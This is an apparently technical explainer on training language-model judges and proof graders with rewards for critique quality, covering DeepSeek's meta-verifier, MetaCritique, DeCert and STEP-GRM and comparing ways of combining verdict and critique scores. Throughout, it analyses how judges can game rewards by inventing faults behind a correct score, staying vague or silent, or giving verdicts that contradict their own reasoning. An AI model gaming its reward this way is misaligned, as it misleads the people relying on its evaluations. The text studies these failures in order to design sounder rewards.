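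Better verdicts largely explain this. A model that wrongly answers "not mentioned" cites nothing and scores 0 for evidence, so correcting the verdict automatically improves the evidence score. The result comes from a single training run, but the same problem could affect tests of a quotation reward on judges. A fair test would compare quotations from judges that reached the same verdict.

### Checking whether reported faults exist

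A grader can check a claim whether or not it comes with a quotation. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained a model to grade mathematical proofs (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The proof grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and scores the proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Unlike a judge, it assesses one answer at a time.

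DeepSeek first trained the proof grader to reproduce the scores that mathematicians had given. If the correct score is $s$ and the grader's score is $s'$, the reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A proof grader could earn the full reward for grading a flawed proof by giving the right score but inventing the faults. This is another case of spurious correctness, with three possible verdicts instead of two.

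To prevent it, mathematicians rated some of the proof grader's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict their ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. If every reported fault is spurious, it rates the analysis 0. If some are real and others spurious, it gives 0.5. If all are real, it gives 1, or 0.5 if the analysis is badly expressed or its score doesn't fit the faults. It ignores praise. The new reward was

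$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the analysis follows the required format and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is a product, a right score is worth nothing if every fault is imaginary.

The table shows the rewards for a correctly formatted analysis of a proof with one minor error, which deserves 0.5.

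| Analysis | Score given | Reward before | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the real error | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the real error and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row reflects the meta-verifier's instructions, which are to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones. The meta-verifier penalizes false accusations but not missed errors. Only $R_{\text{score}}$ penalizes missed errors, so a verifier that reports no faults in a fundamentally flawed proof and gives it a score of 1 earns no reward.

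On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. On this scale, that means the share of analyses with something wrong fell from 15–30% to 4–8%. The meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, so part of the improvement may come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Lai and colleagues similarly found that R-Align improved critiques much more than verdicts.

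DeepSeek also made its proof-writing model assess its own proofs, with the proof counting for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A model that submitted a worthless proof could still earn that 24% by accurately describing the proof's faults, but it earned nothing if it called the proof correct. Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment because the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found errors.

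The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Many other factors also contributed, including heavy computation on each problem, so the result is weak evidence of the meta-verifier's own effect.

DeepSeek's method is harder to apply to judges for two reasons. First, experts can usually agree on whether a proof contains a particular gap, but not on whether an advertisement sounds flat. Second, a verifier that reports no problems in a proof is implying that the proof is correct, so the score can show that it missed one. A judge that finds no fault in either response must still choose one and will be right about half the time, so its choice often won't show that it missed something.

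### Counting true claims

The meta-verifier's rating is coarse, so an analysis that reports nine real faults and one invented one gets the same 0.5 as an analysis that reports one real fault and nine invented ones. A grader has to count claims to tell them apart.

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces MetaCritique, which scores a critique by checking its individual claims. GPT-4 splits the critique into its smallest self-contained claims, reads the question, the answer under review and a reference answer, and marks each claim true or false. Precision is the share of claims marked true. GPT-4 also splits a reference critique into claims, and recall is the share of those claims that the original critique covers. F1 combines precision and recall.

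RM-NLHF's precision, by contrast, depends on how many of a critique's arguments match those in a human critique. Suppose a critique makes five core arguments, three of which are true and match the human critique. Its precision under RM-NLHF is 0.6 whether the other two are true or invented. Under MetaCritique, its precision is 1 if the other two are true and 0.6 if they are invented.

Sun, Li and colleagues scored critiques by people and by several models available in 2023:

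| Source of critiques | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
| AUTO-J | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| UltraCM | 73.6 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| SelFee | 69.6 | 51.1 | 54.2 |

Human critiques had the smallest share of false claims, but three of the four models missed less. The human critiques were also shorter, averaging 3.3 claims in the dataset used to test MetaCritique, compared with 8.1 for model critiques and 7.0 for reference critiques. Rewarding only precision would rank the human critiques first, but rewarding F1, which also accounts for omissions, would rank them fourth. The pattern was similar in tests of CriticGPT, where people invented fewer bugs than the model but also caught fewer.

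GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on whether claims were true about 89% of the time for human critiques and 88% for model critiques, close to another person's rate of agreement. Its accuracy on model critiques dropped to 81% when it did not write a reference answer first. Evidently, checking a claim against the response alone is not enough when the claim depends on what the right answer is.

MetaCritique's F1 scores for model critiques also correlated at 0.89 with human-derived scores, compared with 0.39 when GPT-4 rated each critique from 1 to 7. The comparison favours MetaCritique because the human-derived scores used the same formula, claims and GPT-4 references. People replaced GPT-4 only in the true-or-false decisions.

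In a more independent test, GPT-4 revised answers using two different critiques. The critique that MetaCritique scored higher led to the better revision more often, according to both GPT-4 and people. Sun, Li and colleagues did not use the scores to train a critic, so the effect of such training is unknown. They also warn that recall is a poor measure for creative tasks, since people can make many different useful suggestions about the same piece of writing.

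### How a penalty changes what a judge claims

Suppose a true claim earns a judge $b$, a false one costs it $c$, and saying nothing earns 0. If the judge's claim has probability $p$ of being true, its expected reward is

$$pb - (1-p)c$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the penalty for a false claim equals the reward for a true one, the judge should make any claim that is more likely true than false. If the penalty is four times the reward, the judge needs to be more than 80% sure. OpenAI's newer code reviewer uses the same rule, but also accounts for the effort of checking a comment. The judge doesn't have to calculate anything for the rule to apply, because training gradually makes the kinds of claim that earn a positive reward on average more common and the others rarer.

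Take a judge that could make five claims, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 of being true:

| Cost of a false claim | Claims worth making | Expected true | Expected false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3.40 | 1.60 | 68% |
| $b$ | 4 | 3.10 | 0.90 | 78% |
| $4b$ | 2 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 90% |
| $9b$ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |

In this example, a small penalty removes 0.7 false claims and only 0.3 true ones. Raising the penalty from $b$ to $4b$ removes another 0.7 false claims but also 1.3 true ones. With a penalty above $19b$, the judge does best to say nothing.

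If the checker makes mistakes, an even smaller penalty can make silence the judge's best option. A checker that gives the wrong answer one time in ten marks a claim as true with probability $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$, which can never exceed 0.9. With a penalty of $4b$, the judge now needs to be more than 87.5% sure. With a penalty of $9b$ or more, no claim is worth making, even if it is certainly true. With GPT-4's accuracy in MetaCritique, a tenfold penalty for false statements would teach a judge to stay silent.

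Using precision as the reward also discourages judges from making claims. Adding a claim raises the expected share of true claims only if that claim is more likely to be true than the average of those already made. The judge in the example would therefore make only its safest claim, for an expected precision of 0.95. Adding its second safest claim would lower this to 0.90.

A judge can also avoid penalties by being vague. A vague claim is always at least as likely to be true as a specific claim that implies it. "A follows the instructions less well" is safer than "A never names Tips", which is safer than "A never names Tips, and its first slogan has 119 characters". If all three earn $b$ when true, a judge has no reason to make the more useful ones. Statements of taste, such as praise for B's emoji, are safest of all if the checker lets them pass, because they are hard to prove wrong.

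### Requiring coverage

A penalty for false claims therefore needs to be paired with a penalty for missing important issues. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues) does this by scoring coverage as well as soundness.

Soundness measures whether a critique's claims are valid, based on checking the claims against the responses and checking the links between claims. The score for each evaluation criterion, such as following the request, is the validity of its weakest claim, and the overall score weights the criteria by importance. A criterion with no claims scores 1, so an empty critique is perfectly sound, and adding a claim can never raise the score.

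For coverage, a model first reads the request and both responses and lists the issues that matter to the comparison, each with a weight $\rho_t$. It does not see the judge's critique or verdict. The score is

$$S_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\max_P \sum_{t,j} \rho_t\, P_{tj}\, m_{tj}\, q_j}{\sum_t \rho_t}$$

where $m_{tj}$, from 0 to 1, measures how well claim $j$ addresses issue $t$, and $q_j$ is the claim's validity. $P_{tj}$ is 1 for matched pairs and 0 otherwise, and each claim can match only one issue. A vague claim gets a low $m_{tj}$ and cannot count for several issues at once, while a false claim gets little credit because its validity is low.

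Suppose the issues for the advertisements are the missing name (weight 3), the limit (3), the missing idea of playing in advance (2) and the hashtags (1). Following the request accounts for three-quarters of the evaluation and writing quality for the rest. The checker gives full validity to the claims about the two omissions, but only 0.7 to the claim that A breaks the limit, because it is unclear how to count. An invented claim about spelling gets 0.05.

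| Critique | Soundness | Coverage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A never names Tips | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Adds that B omits playing in advance and A breaks the limit | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Also adds that A is full of spelling mistakes | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

The judge now gains by making the uncertain claim about the limit but loses by inventing spelling mistakes. The full method adds a third score, decision support, and takes the cube root of the product of all three, so a critique with no coverage still gets 0.

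The list of issues is a kind of reference, and a model can get it wrong. Omissions from it do less harm than omissions from the reference for RM-NLHF's F1. If the list leaves out a genuine fault, a judge that reports the fault gets no extra coverage but isn't penalized as long as the checker accepts the claim as valid. A mistaken entry does more harm than a missing one, as a mistaken key point does in EnGRICH.

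Other systems have no list of issues but still discourage critics from staying silent. CriticGPT's search forces the critic to highlight another passage. DeepSeek generates several analyses of the same proof, because one may catch a fault that another misses, and uses the meta-verifier to confirm the faults they report. Shao and colleagues found that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. This procedure entirely replaced human scoring of new proofs in their last two rounds of training.

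*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for supporting its answers with the supplied documents, and also for declining to answer when the documents do not contain enough information. The equivalent for a judge would be a reward for saying that two responses have no important difference between them. Most verdict-only rewards don't allow that answer, so a judge that has to justify an arbitrary choice has a strong incentive to find some difference to cite.

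## Whether the claims are enough for the verdict

True claims may not be enough to justify a verdict, as with some of o3-mini's claims for the Tips advertisements. They can also support the other response, as when a critique describes worse faults in A than in B but the verdict favors A.

Whether the reasons are enough for a verdict depends on how they combine. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions governed by written rules, includes a case with three conditions. A model correctly classified the first as met, the second as unknown and the third as failed. It reached the correct negative decision but cited only the third condition as the reason, so the benchmark marked its reasoning incomplete. If the rule requires all three conditions, that mark is too strict, because one failed condition is enough for a negative decision.

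One could ask a model whether the reasons are enough for the verdict. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) does this for European Court of Human Rights cases, asking separately whether passages support the claim that an article applies and whether they are sufficient for it. Sun and colleagues calculate whether the reasons are enough instead of asking a model.

### A critique as a graph of claims

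The DeCert (Decision-Certificate Supervision) method makes the judge fill in a form. For each evaluation criterion, the judge writes an observation about each response, names a winner or a tie, and explains why. It then writes a short summary and gives its verdict. DeCert turns the completed form into a graph that links each claim to the claims that support it. This extraction step may only organize what the critique states, not supply missing reasons.

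Each claim $j$ gets two scores from 0 to 1. The first, $g_j$, measures whether the evidence supports its factual content, and the second, $\ell_j$, whether it follows from its premises. A plain observation has no premises, so its $\ell_j$ is 1. The validity of a claim is then

$$q_j = \min_{h}\; g_h\,\ell_h$$

where $h$ runs over the claim itself and everything it rests on. A claim can therefore be no sounder than its weakest premise.

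In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answers 6.62 hours. Response B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and answers about five minutes. Suppose a critique consists of the observation that B made this error (scored 0.95), the inference that B's answer is wrong (0.9) and the conclusion that A is more correct (0.95). The conclusion's validity is the lowest of these scores, 0.9. If the observation were false and scored 0.1, the conclusion's validity could be no higher than 0.1, however well it followed. Taking the minimum also avoids penalizing long arguments. Ten steps scored 0.9 each still give 0.9, whereas multiplying the scores would give 0.35.

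The soundness and coverage scores use these validities. For coverage, GPT-4o-mini lists up to six issues and labels each with an importance from 1 to 3 and the response it favours. A claim earns full, half or no credit depending on how well it matches an issue, and none if it favours the other response.

### A solver's steps and a judge's reasons

Checking reasoning piece by piece is an older idea in mathematics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a process reward model as one that estimates whether an intermediate step of a solution is useful or correct. On the light problem, such a model would mark B's conversion as wrong. DeCert instead checks the judge's claim about that conversion, and would mark a critique as wrong for calling five minutes correct.

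Process reward modeling can look like rewarding critiques, because some process reward models also write critiques. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes generative versions that write an analysis of a step and then score the step. But the score is for the solver's step, and nothing in that procedure checks the analysis.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to label every step and to predict whether the whole solution is correct, but rewards only the prediction. The paper argues that this encourages the model to check steps faithfully when a correct prediction depends on tracking which steps are valid. That is often the case in mathematics, where one invalid step can ruin a solution. It is less true of choosing between two responses, because the preferred response may have real faults and the judge also has to weigh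 faults against each other.

### The least support for the verdict

DeCert does this weighing with fixed weights. For each criterion $k$, let $d_k$ run from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better), and let $\omega_k$ be the criterion's weight, with all weights adding up to 1. The verified claims usually don't fix $d_k$ exactly, but they may confine it to a range from $L_k$ to $U_k$. DeCert then assumes the values within those ranges that are least favourable to the verdict. With $v = 1$ for a verdict of A and $v = -1$ for B, the minimum support is

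$$B = \sum_k \omega_k \min(vL_k,\; vU_k)$$

This takes the bottom of each range for a verdict of A, and the top with its sign reversed for a verdict of B. Decision support is $(1+B)/2$, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means the verdict holds for every combination of values that the verified claims allow.

Suppose there are two criteria with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the verdict is A. The verified claims show that A is better on the first criterion by at least 0.5. Whether the claims are enough for the verdict depends on what the critique established about the second criterion.

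| Second criterion | Range | Minimum support | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never discussed | −1 to 1 | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | 0.45 |
| Established tie | 0 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 0.65 |
| A better by at least 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B better by the full amount | −1 | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | 0.45 |

A critique that never discusses the second criterion scores the same as one that concedes it completely. The omission doesn't count as a tie because a tie is a finding that the responses are about equal, and B could have a large advantage on a criterion the critique doesn't discuss. If DeCert dropped undiscussed criteria and rescaled the other weights, the first row would score 0.75, more than the second. A judge could then raise its score by leaving out any criterion on which its chosen response did not win.

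Verifying a fault does not always narrow a criterion's range. An error in B does not show that A is more correct, because A may contain a worse one. If no verified conclusion compares the two responses on a criterion, the criterion's range stays at −1 to 1. If the verified conclusions contradict each other, DeCert rejects the critique.

In the earlier example of the Tips advertisements, following the request carried three-quarters of the weight and writing quality one-quarter. Even if o3-mini's remarks about emoji and labels proved that B was much better written, they would not show which response followed the request better. The minimum support would be 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and the score 0.25. A critique that proved only that B followed the request much better would score 0.75.

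### Weights fixed in advance

The weights do not depend on the request, only on its domain. Sun and colleagues used a language model to write the evaluation policies.

| Criterion | Code and science | General | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Following instructions | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Right language | – | – | 0.20 |
| Completeness | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
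| Clarity | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A weighted sum cannot express that one fault is decisive. Suppose a critique proves only that A's program works and B's crashes. Most programmers would consider this enough to choose A, but the formula gives 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, for a score of 0.40. To reach 0.70, the critique would also need to say that A and B tie on instructions, completeness and clarity. GPT-4o-mini may mark a single issue as decisive, but that affects only coverage.

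The form allows the judge to omit a criterion that makes no difference, but the formula penalizes the omission. The formula also gives its highest score, 1, only when the chosen response wins on every criterion. Truthfully conceding a criterion to the other response lowers the score, so the judge has an incentive to favour its chosen response on each one, and soundness has to catch the resulting false claims.

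### Training on critiques with the same verdict

Sun and colleagues took about 12,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, balanced across its four areas, and collected three judgements of each from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B.

When some of the eight verdicts were right and others wrong, the team paired the best judgement with the worst, ranking any judgement with a right verdict above any with a wrong one. When all eight were right, it paired the highest-scoring critique with the lowest-scoring one and kept the pair if their scores differed by more than 0.25. It discarded comparisons on which all the usable verdicts were wrong.

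Both critiques in one pair from the light problem chose A, but the worse one called five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A for using the usual rounded speed of light.

| Critique | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the conversion error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Accepts the wrong answer | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

The team first trained each judge to imitate about 10,000 of the best judgements, and then applied DPO to about 8,000 pairs, some 3,000 of which had the same correct verdict on both sides. For a better judgement $J^+$ and a worse one $J^-$, DPO minimizes

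$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(J^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(J^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(J^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(J^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the judge now gives a judgement, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before DPO began, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693. If $J^+$ becomes twice as likely and $J^-$ half as likely, it falls to 0.626. The formula contains no score and no verdict. The scores matter only in choosing the pairs, so a pair with a gap of 0.26 counts as much as one with a gap of 0.49.

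### Compared with verdict-only training

The verdict-only judges learned from the same source, but their training examples were chosen only by whether the verdict was right. The table gives percentages of correct verdicts. For JudgeBench, a verdict counts as correct only if the judge is right with the responses in both orders.

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdict only | 63.3 | 39.1 |
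| Llama-3.1-8B | DeCert | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict only | 73.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeCert | 76.2 | 52.0 |

Both judges improved on both tests, which is more convincing than any single gain. If JudgeBench again had 350 pairs, the gains on it amount to only 12 and 13 pairs. The Qwen judge also beat the published R-Align judge, which scored 72.8 and 48.6 on the same tests, but Qwen had already matched R-Align after verdict-only training.

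Part of the gain may come from imitating GPT-4o, a stronger model than either judge. Verdict-only training drew on the same judgements, but DeCert may have picked GPT-4o's more often, because a list of issues from GPT-4o-mini probably resembles the issues GPT-4o would mention. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the chosen critiques came from each model.

The paper attributes much of the improvement to the pairs with the same verdict. With these pairs, Llama's accuracy under both orders on RM-Bench was 52.9%, against 46.7% with verdict-only training. The pairs also increased the amount of training data, and no comparison added the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Changing the required gap to 0.15 (51.9%) or 0.20 (52.4%) made little difference to this accuracy.

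Another ablation is harder to explain. When the team averaged the three scores instead of taking the cube root of their product, Llama scored 43.0% on RM-Bench, below verdict-only training, but slightly above it on JudgeBench (40.6% against 39.1%). Averaging lets a high score make up for a low one. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67, but their product is 0. Averaging also narrows the gaps between critiques, so fewer pairs may have passed the threshold. Even so, a drop of almost ten points suggests that the benefit depends heavily on details of the scoring, or that results vary considerably between training runs.

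### Accuracy in both response orders

The paper's headline result is a gain of up to 14.8 points in accuracy under both response orders. That is Llama's improvement on HelpSteer3 over the base judge, which had no preference training. Training the judge to imitate good judgements produced 8.9 of those points before DPO began.

The advantage over verdict-only training under both orders was 6.2 points for Llama on RM-Bench, and 3.5 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen on JudgeBench. HelpSteer3 has no verdict-only result for comparison.

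Accuracy under both orders can rise because a judge makes fewer mistakes or because it changes its mind less often when the responses swap places. The published figures for HelpSteer3 allow a breakdown, in per cent:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Choice changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 45.2 | 16.0 | 38.8 |
| Llama, DeCert | 60.0 | 14.2 | 25.8 |
| Qwen, base | 53.6 | 14.3 | 32.1 |
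| Qwen, DeCert | 62.9 | 18.5 | 18.6 |

Nearly all of Llama's gain came from changing its choice less often when the order of the responses was swapped. Qwen also became much more consistent, but the share of comparisons it got wrong in both orders rose by 4.2 percentage points. The training included no swapped pairs, so the added consistency is a real side effect, but some of it consists of repeating the same mistake in both orders.

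### Better critiques by other measures

Training with DeCert also brought the critiques closer to the human points in HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues measured this using the average precision that Binghai Wang and colleagues had introduced. The base judge scored 0.206, compared with 0.221 after training without the same-verdict pairs and 0.262 after training with them. DeCert never uses human reasons, so this gain cannot come from learning to match them directly.

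Non sequiturs fell from 21.5% to 3.3% of the individual reasons. Vague claims that a response was correct, with no concrete evidence, fell only from 35.0% to 25.1% and remained the most common flaw.

The team also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the critique changed too. The assessment of that issue changed in 88.9% of Llama's critiques, up from 64.5%, and in 93.4% of Qwen's, up from 87.2%. The critiques therefore reflect changes in the responses more often, but this does not establish that the verdicts follow from the critiques.

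### Testing the scores themselves

Sun and colleagues deliberately damaged 2,000 judgements to see what each score detects. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each score fell by more than 0.05.

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 89.5 |
| Key reasons removed | 30.4 | 64.1 | 47.8 | 67.4 |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 92.0 |

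The three scores pick up different faults, and only decision support reliably detects a verdict that contradicts its critique. False alarms were also fairly common, with the combined score falling by more than 0.05 in 16.5% of cases where the edit added a real but secondary advantage of the losing response, and in 20.5% where it added a true but irrelevant detail.

The decision support column does not fit the formula well. Invented evidence should fail verification, leave its criterion open and lower the score, but it did so only 19.5% of the time. Removing a verified conclusion in the winner's favour should lower the score by that criterion's full weight, which is at least 0.10, yet the test caught only 47.8% of removals. In the light example, the critique that accepted the wrong answer still received 1.000.

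Some of the removed conclusions may never have passed verification, and a lenient threshold could let weak ones through. But according to the paper's appendix, "omitted criteria are excluded from score aggregation". If this includes criteria that a critique skips, as well as those a domain does not use, the program ignored skipped criteria instead of counting them against the verdict. Decision support may then have measured little more than whether the verdict agreed with the winners the judge had named.

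Agreement between a critique and its verdict is a weak sign that the verdict is good. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 comparisons in seven languages. They showed people a sample of the judges' critiques, without the request or the responses, and asked which preference each critique expressed. When the judge's verdict was wrong, meaning that it disagreed with a single annotator's, readers recovered that verdict from 87% of the critiques and the right one from only 2%. Agreement also doesn't show whether the critique or the verdict came first. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it than critiques written before it in seven of eight settings.

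Coverage may do better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, critiques with right verdicts covered 36–39% of the human reasoning by an automatic measure, while critiques with wrong verdicts covered 21–23%. But DeCert's list of issues is a rough guide to that reasoning. On 500 comparisons with human-annotated issues, GPT-4o-mini's lists had a recall of 0.293 and a precision of 0.317. A listed issue that no annotator mentioned may still be real, but the lists left out many of the issues people cared about.

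### Judging each criterion separately

Another way to stop the verdict from influencing the reasons is to have a second model judge each criterion without seeing the verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called STEP-GRM. The judge writes its own criteria, marks whether each favours A, B or neither, and gives a verdict. A small model called the probe then compares the two responses on one criterion at a time. The judge's reward includes the share of its criterion-level judgements that match the probe's, and this counts as much as getting the verdict right. During training, the judge also learns from reference criteria written by a larger model.

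A judge that chooses A and then awards A every criterion loses credit on each criterion where the probe's result is a tie or favors B. Under DeCert, the same judgment earns full decision support if its claims pass verification.

The table gives results on HelpSteer3 as percentages. The middle column shows how closely the judge's criteria match the human reasons, and the last column shows how often the judge picks the right side on the matching criteria.

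| Training | Correct verdicts | Criteria match | Right on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Then verdict-only reward | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Then STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |

Verdict-only training improved verdicts but made the reasons worse, as it had for Binghai Wang and colleagues. The probe accounts for most of the improvement in the last column. Its effect on verdicts was small, about one point on average across RewardBench and RM-Bench for a four-billion-parameter judge. Forcing every criterion to favour one side, with no ties, lowered the same average by only 0.3 points, so the evidence that ties matter is weak.

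STEP-GRM has no equivalent of decision support. Its instructions put objective requirements first and use qualitative standards to break ties, so they allow for a decisive fault, which DeCert's weighted sum does not. But the reward scores the criteria and the verdict separately. A judge could match the probe by favouring B on every criterion, then choose A and still receive the full reward if the label was A.

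## Why critique quality is rewarded only when the verdict is right

Most methods reward a critique only if the verdict matches the preference label, so a judge with a wrong verdict gains nothing by writing a good critique. STEP-GRM instead scores the judge's criteria and its verdict separately, so a good score on one can make up for a bad score on the other.

Let $o$ be 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not, and let $q$ be the critique's score, from 0 to 1. The methods described so far join the two in four ways:

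| Rule | Formula | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | $o\,q$ | Binghai Wang and colleagues |
| Bonus | $o\,(1+\lambda q)$ | Zongqi Wang and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| All or nothing | $o$ if the grader accepts the critique, otherwise 0 | Lai and colleagues |
| Ranking | $(o+\lambda q)/(1+\lambda)$ | Sun and colleagues |

Sun and colleagues use the ranking formula to choose pairs for DPO, not as a reward. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a right verdict with a worthless critique scores 0.67 and a wrong verdict with a perfect critique scores 0.33. Among wrong verdicts, the critique score still decides the order.

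### Six judgements of one pair

Suppose a judge writes six judgements of the same pair. Four verdicts match the label, and their critiques score 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The other two verdicts are wrong, and their critiques score 0.7 and 0.1. The table shows how far each reward is above or below the group's average, which is the comparison GRPO uses. The bonus column uses $\lambda = 0.5$, and the all-or-nothing column assumes the grader accepts critiques scoring above 0.5.

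| Verdict | Critique score | Verdict only | Multiplication | Bonus | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | +0.33 | +0.53 | +0.60 | +0.67 |
| Right | 0.6 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| Right | 0.2 | +0.33 | −0.07 | +0.30 | −0.33 |
| Right | 0 | +0.33 | −0.27 | +0.20 | −0.33 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | −0.67 | −0.27 | −0.80 | −0.33 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.67 | −0.27 | −0.80 | −0.33 |
| *Group average* | | *0.67* | *0.27* | *0.80* | *0.33* |

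The judgement with a right verdict and a critique score of 0 is a lucky guess. A verdict-only reward reinforces it as much as it does the best judgement in the group, and the bonus rule reinforces it too, but less. Multiplication and the all-or-nothing rule discourage it as strongly as they do a wrong verdict.

The bonus rule does not always favour lucky guesses. A lucky guess earns exactly 1, so it falls below average once the group's average passes 1. If a share $p$ of the verdicts are right and their critiques score $\bar{q}$ on average, that happens when

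$$p\,(1+\lambda\bar{q}) > 1$$

In the example, $\bar{q}$ is 0.4, so more than five-sixths of the verdicts would have to be right. The bonus rule therefore discourages lucky guesses on easy comparisons but reinforces them on hard ones, where a judge is more likely to guess.

The all-or-nothing rule gives the sparsest signal. Only two of the six judgements receive any reward, and both receive the same amount although their critiques differ. Lai and colleagues' benchmark results suggest how sparse the signal is in practice. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 72.9% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, but both its verdict and its critique passed in only 39.5%. On PPE-Preference, the figures were 62.2% and 34.1%. Gemini 3 Pro graded these critiques, so the rates under the training grader may have differed.

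With GRPO, the judge learns nothing from a group in which no critique passes, even if some verdicts were right and others wrong. Multiplication has the same problem when every right verdict comes with a critique that scores 0. Lai and colleagues trained with PPO, which compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average, so their judge could still learn from a group of zeros. The bonus rule avoids the problem because a right verdict always gets a reward of at least 1.

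Multiplication can also give a less accurate judge a higher reward if its critiques are better. A judge that is right 80% of the time, and whose critiques score 0.3 when it is right, earns 0.24 on average. One that is right only 60% of the time, but whose critiques score 0.45 when it is right, earns 0.27. With the bonus rule, the first judge earns 0.92 and the second 0.74. The judges trained by Binghai Wang and colleagues show no sign of having lost accuracy this way, since they beat the verdict-only judges on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. None of the five papers compares these rules using the same critique score, so it is unclear how much the choice of rule matters.

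### When every verdict is right

Now suppose that all six verdicts match the label and the critique scores stay the same. A verdict-only reward then teaches the judge nothing, but the other rules still separate the critiques:

| Critique score | Verdict only | Multiplication | Bonus | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
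| 0.2 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

Sun and colleagues would pair the critique that scored 0.8 with the one that scored 0, because the gap exceeds their minimum of 0.25.

The bonus gives half as large a training signal as multiplication here, unless the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, as it does in the work of both Alibaba teams. The standard deviation is also half as large under the bonus rule, so dividing by it gives the best critique an advantage of +1.29 under either rule. With this division, the size of $\lambda$ makes no difference in a group where every verdict is right.

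Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn trivial differences into strong signals. If the six scores were a hundred times closer together, the best critique would still get +1.29, even though its score would be barely higher than the worst one's. Li and colleagues subtract the average without dividing, so small differences stay small. Sun and colleagues use a minimum gap for a similar purpose.

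### Training without the gate

When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded only the critique, the judge began to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. The researchers give no figures, but the result is unsurprising because average precision, which scores the critique, does not depend on the verdict. A judge could list three serious faults in A and still choose A without reducing its reward.

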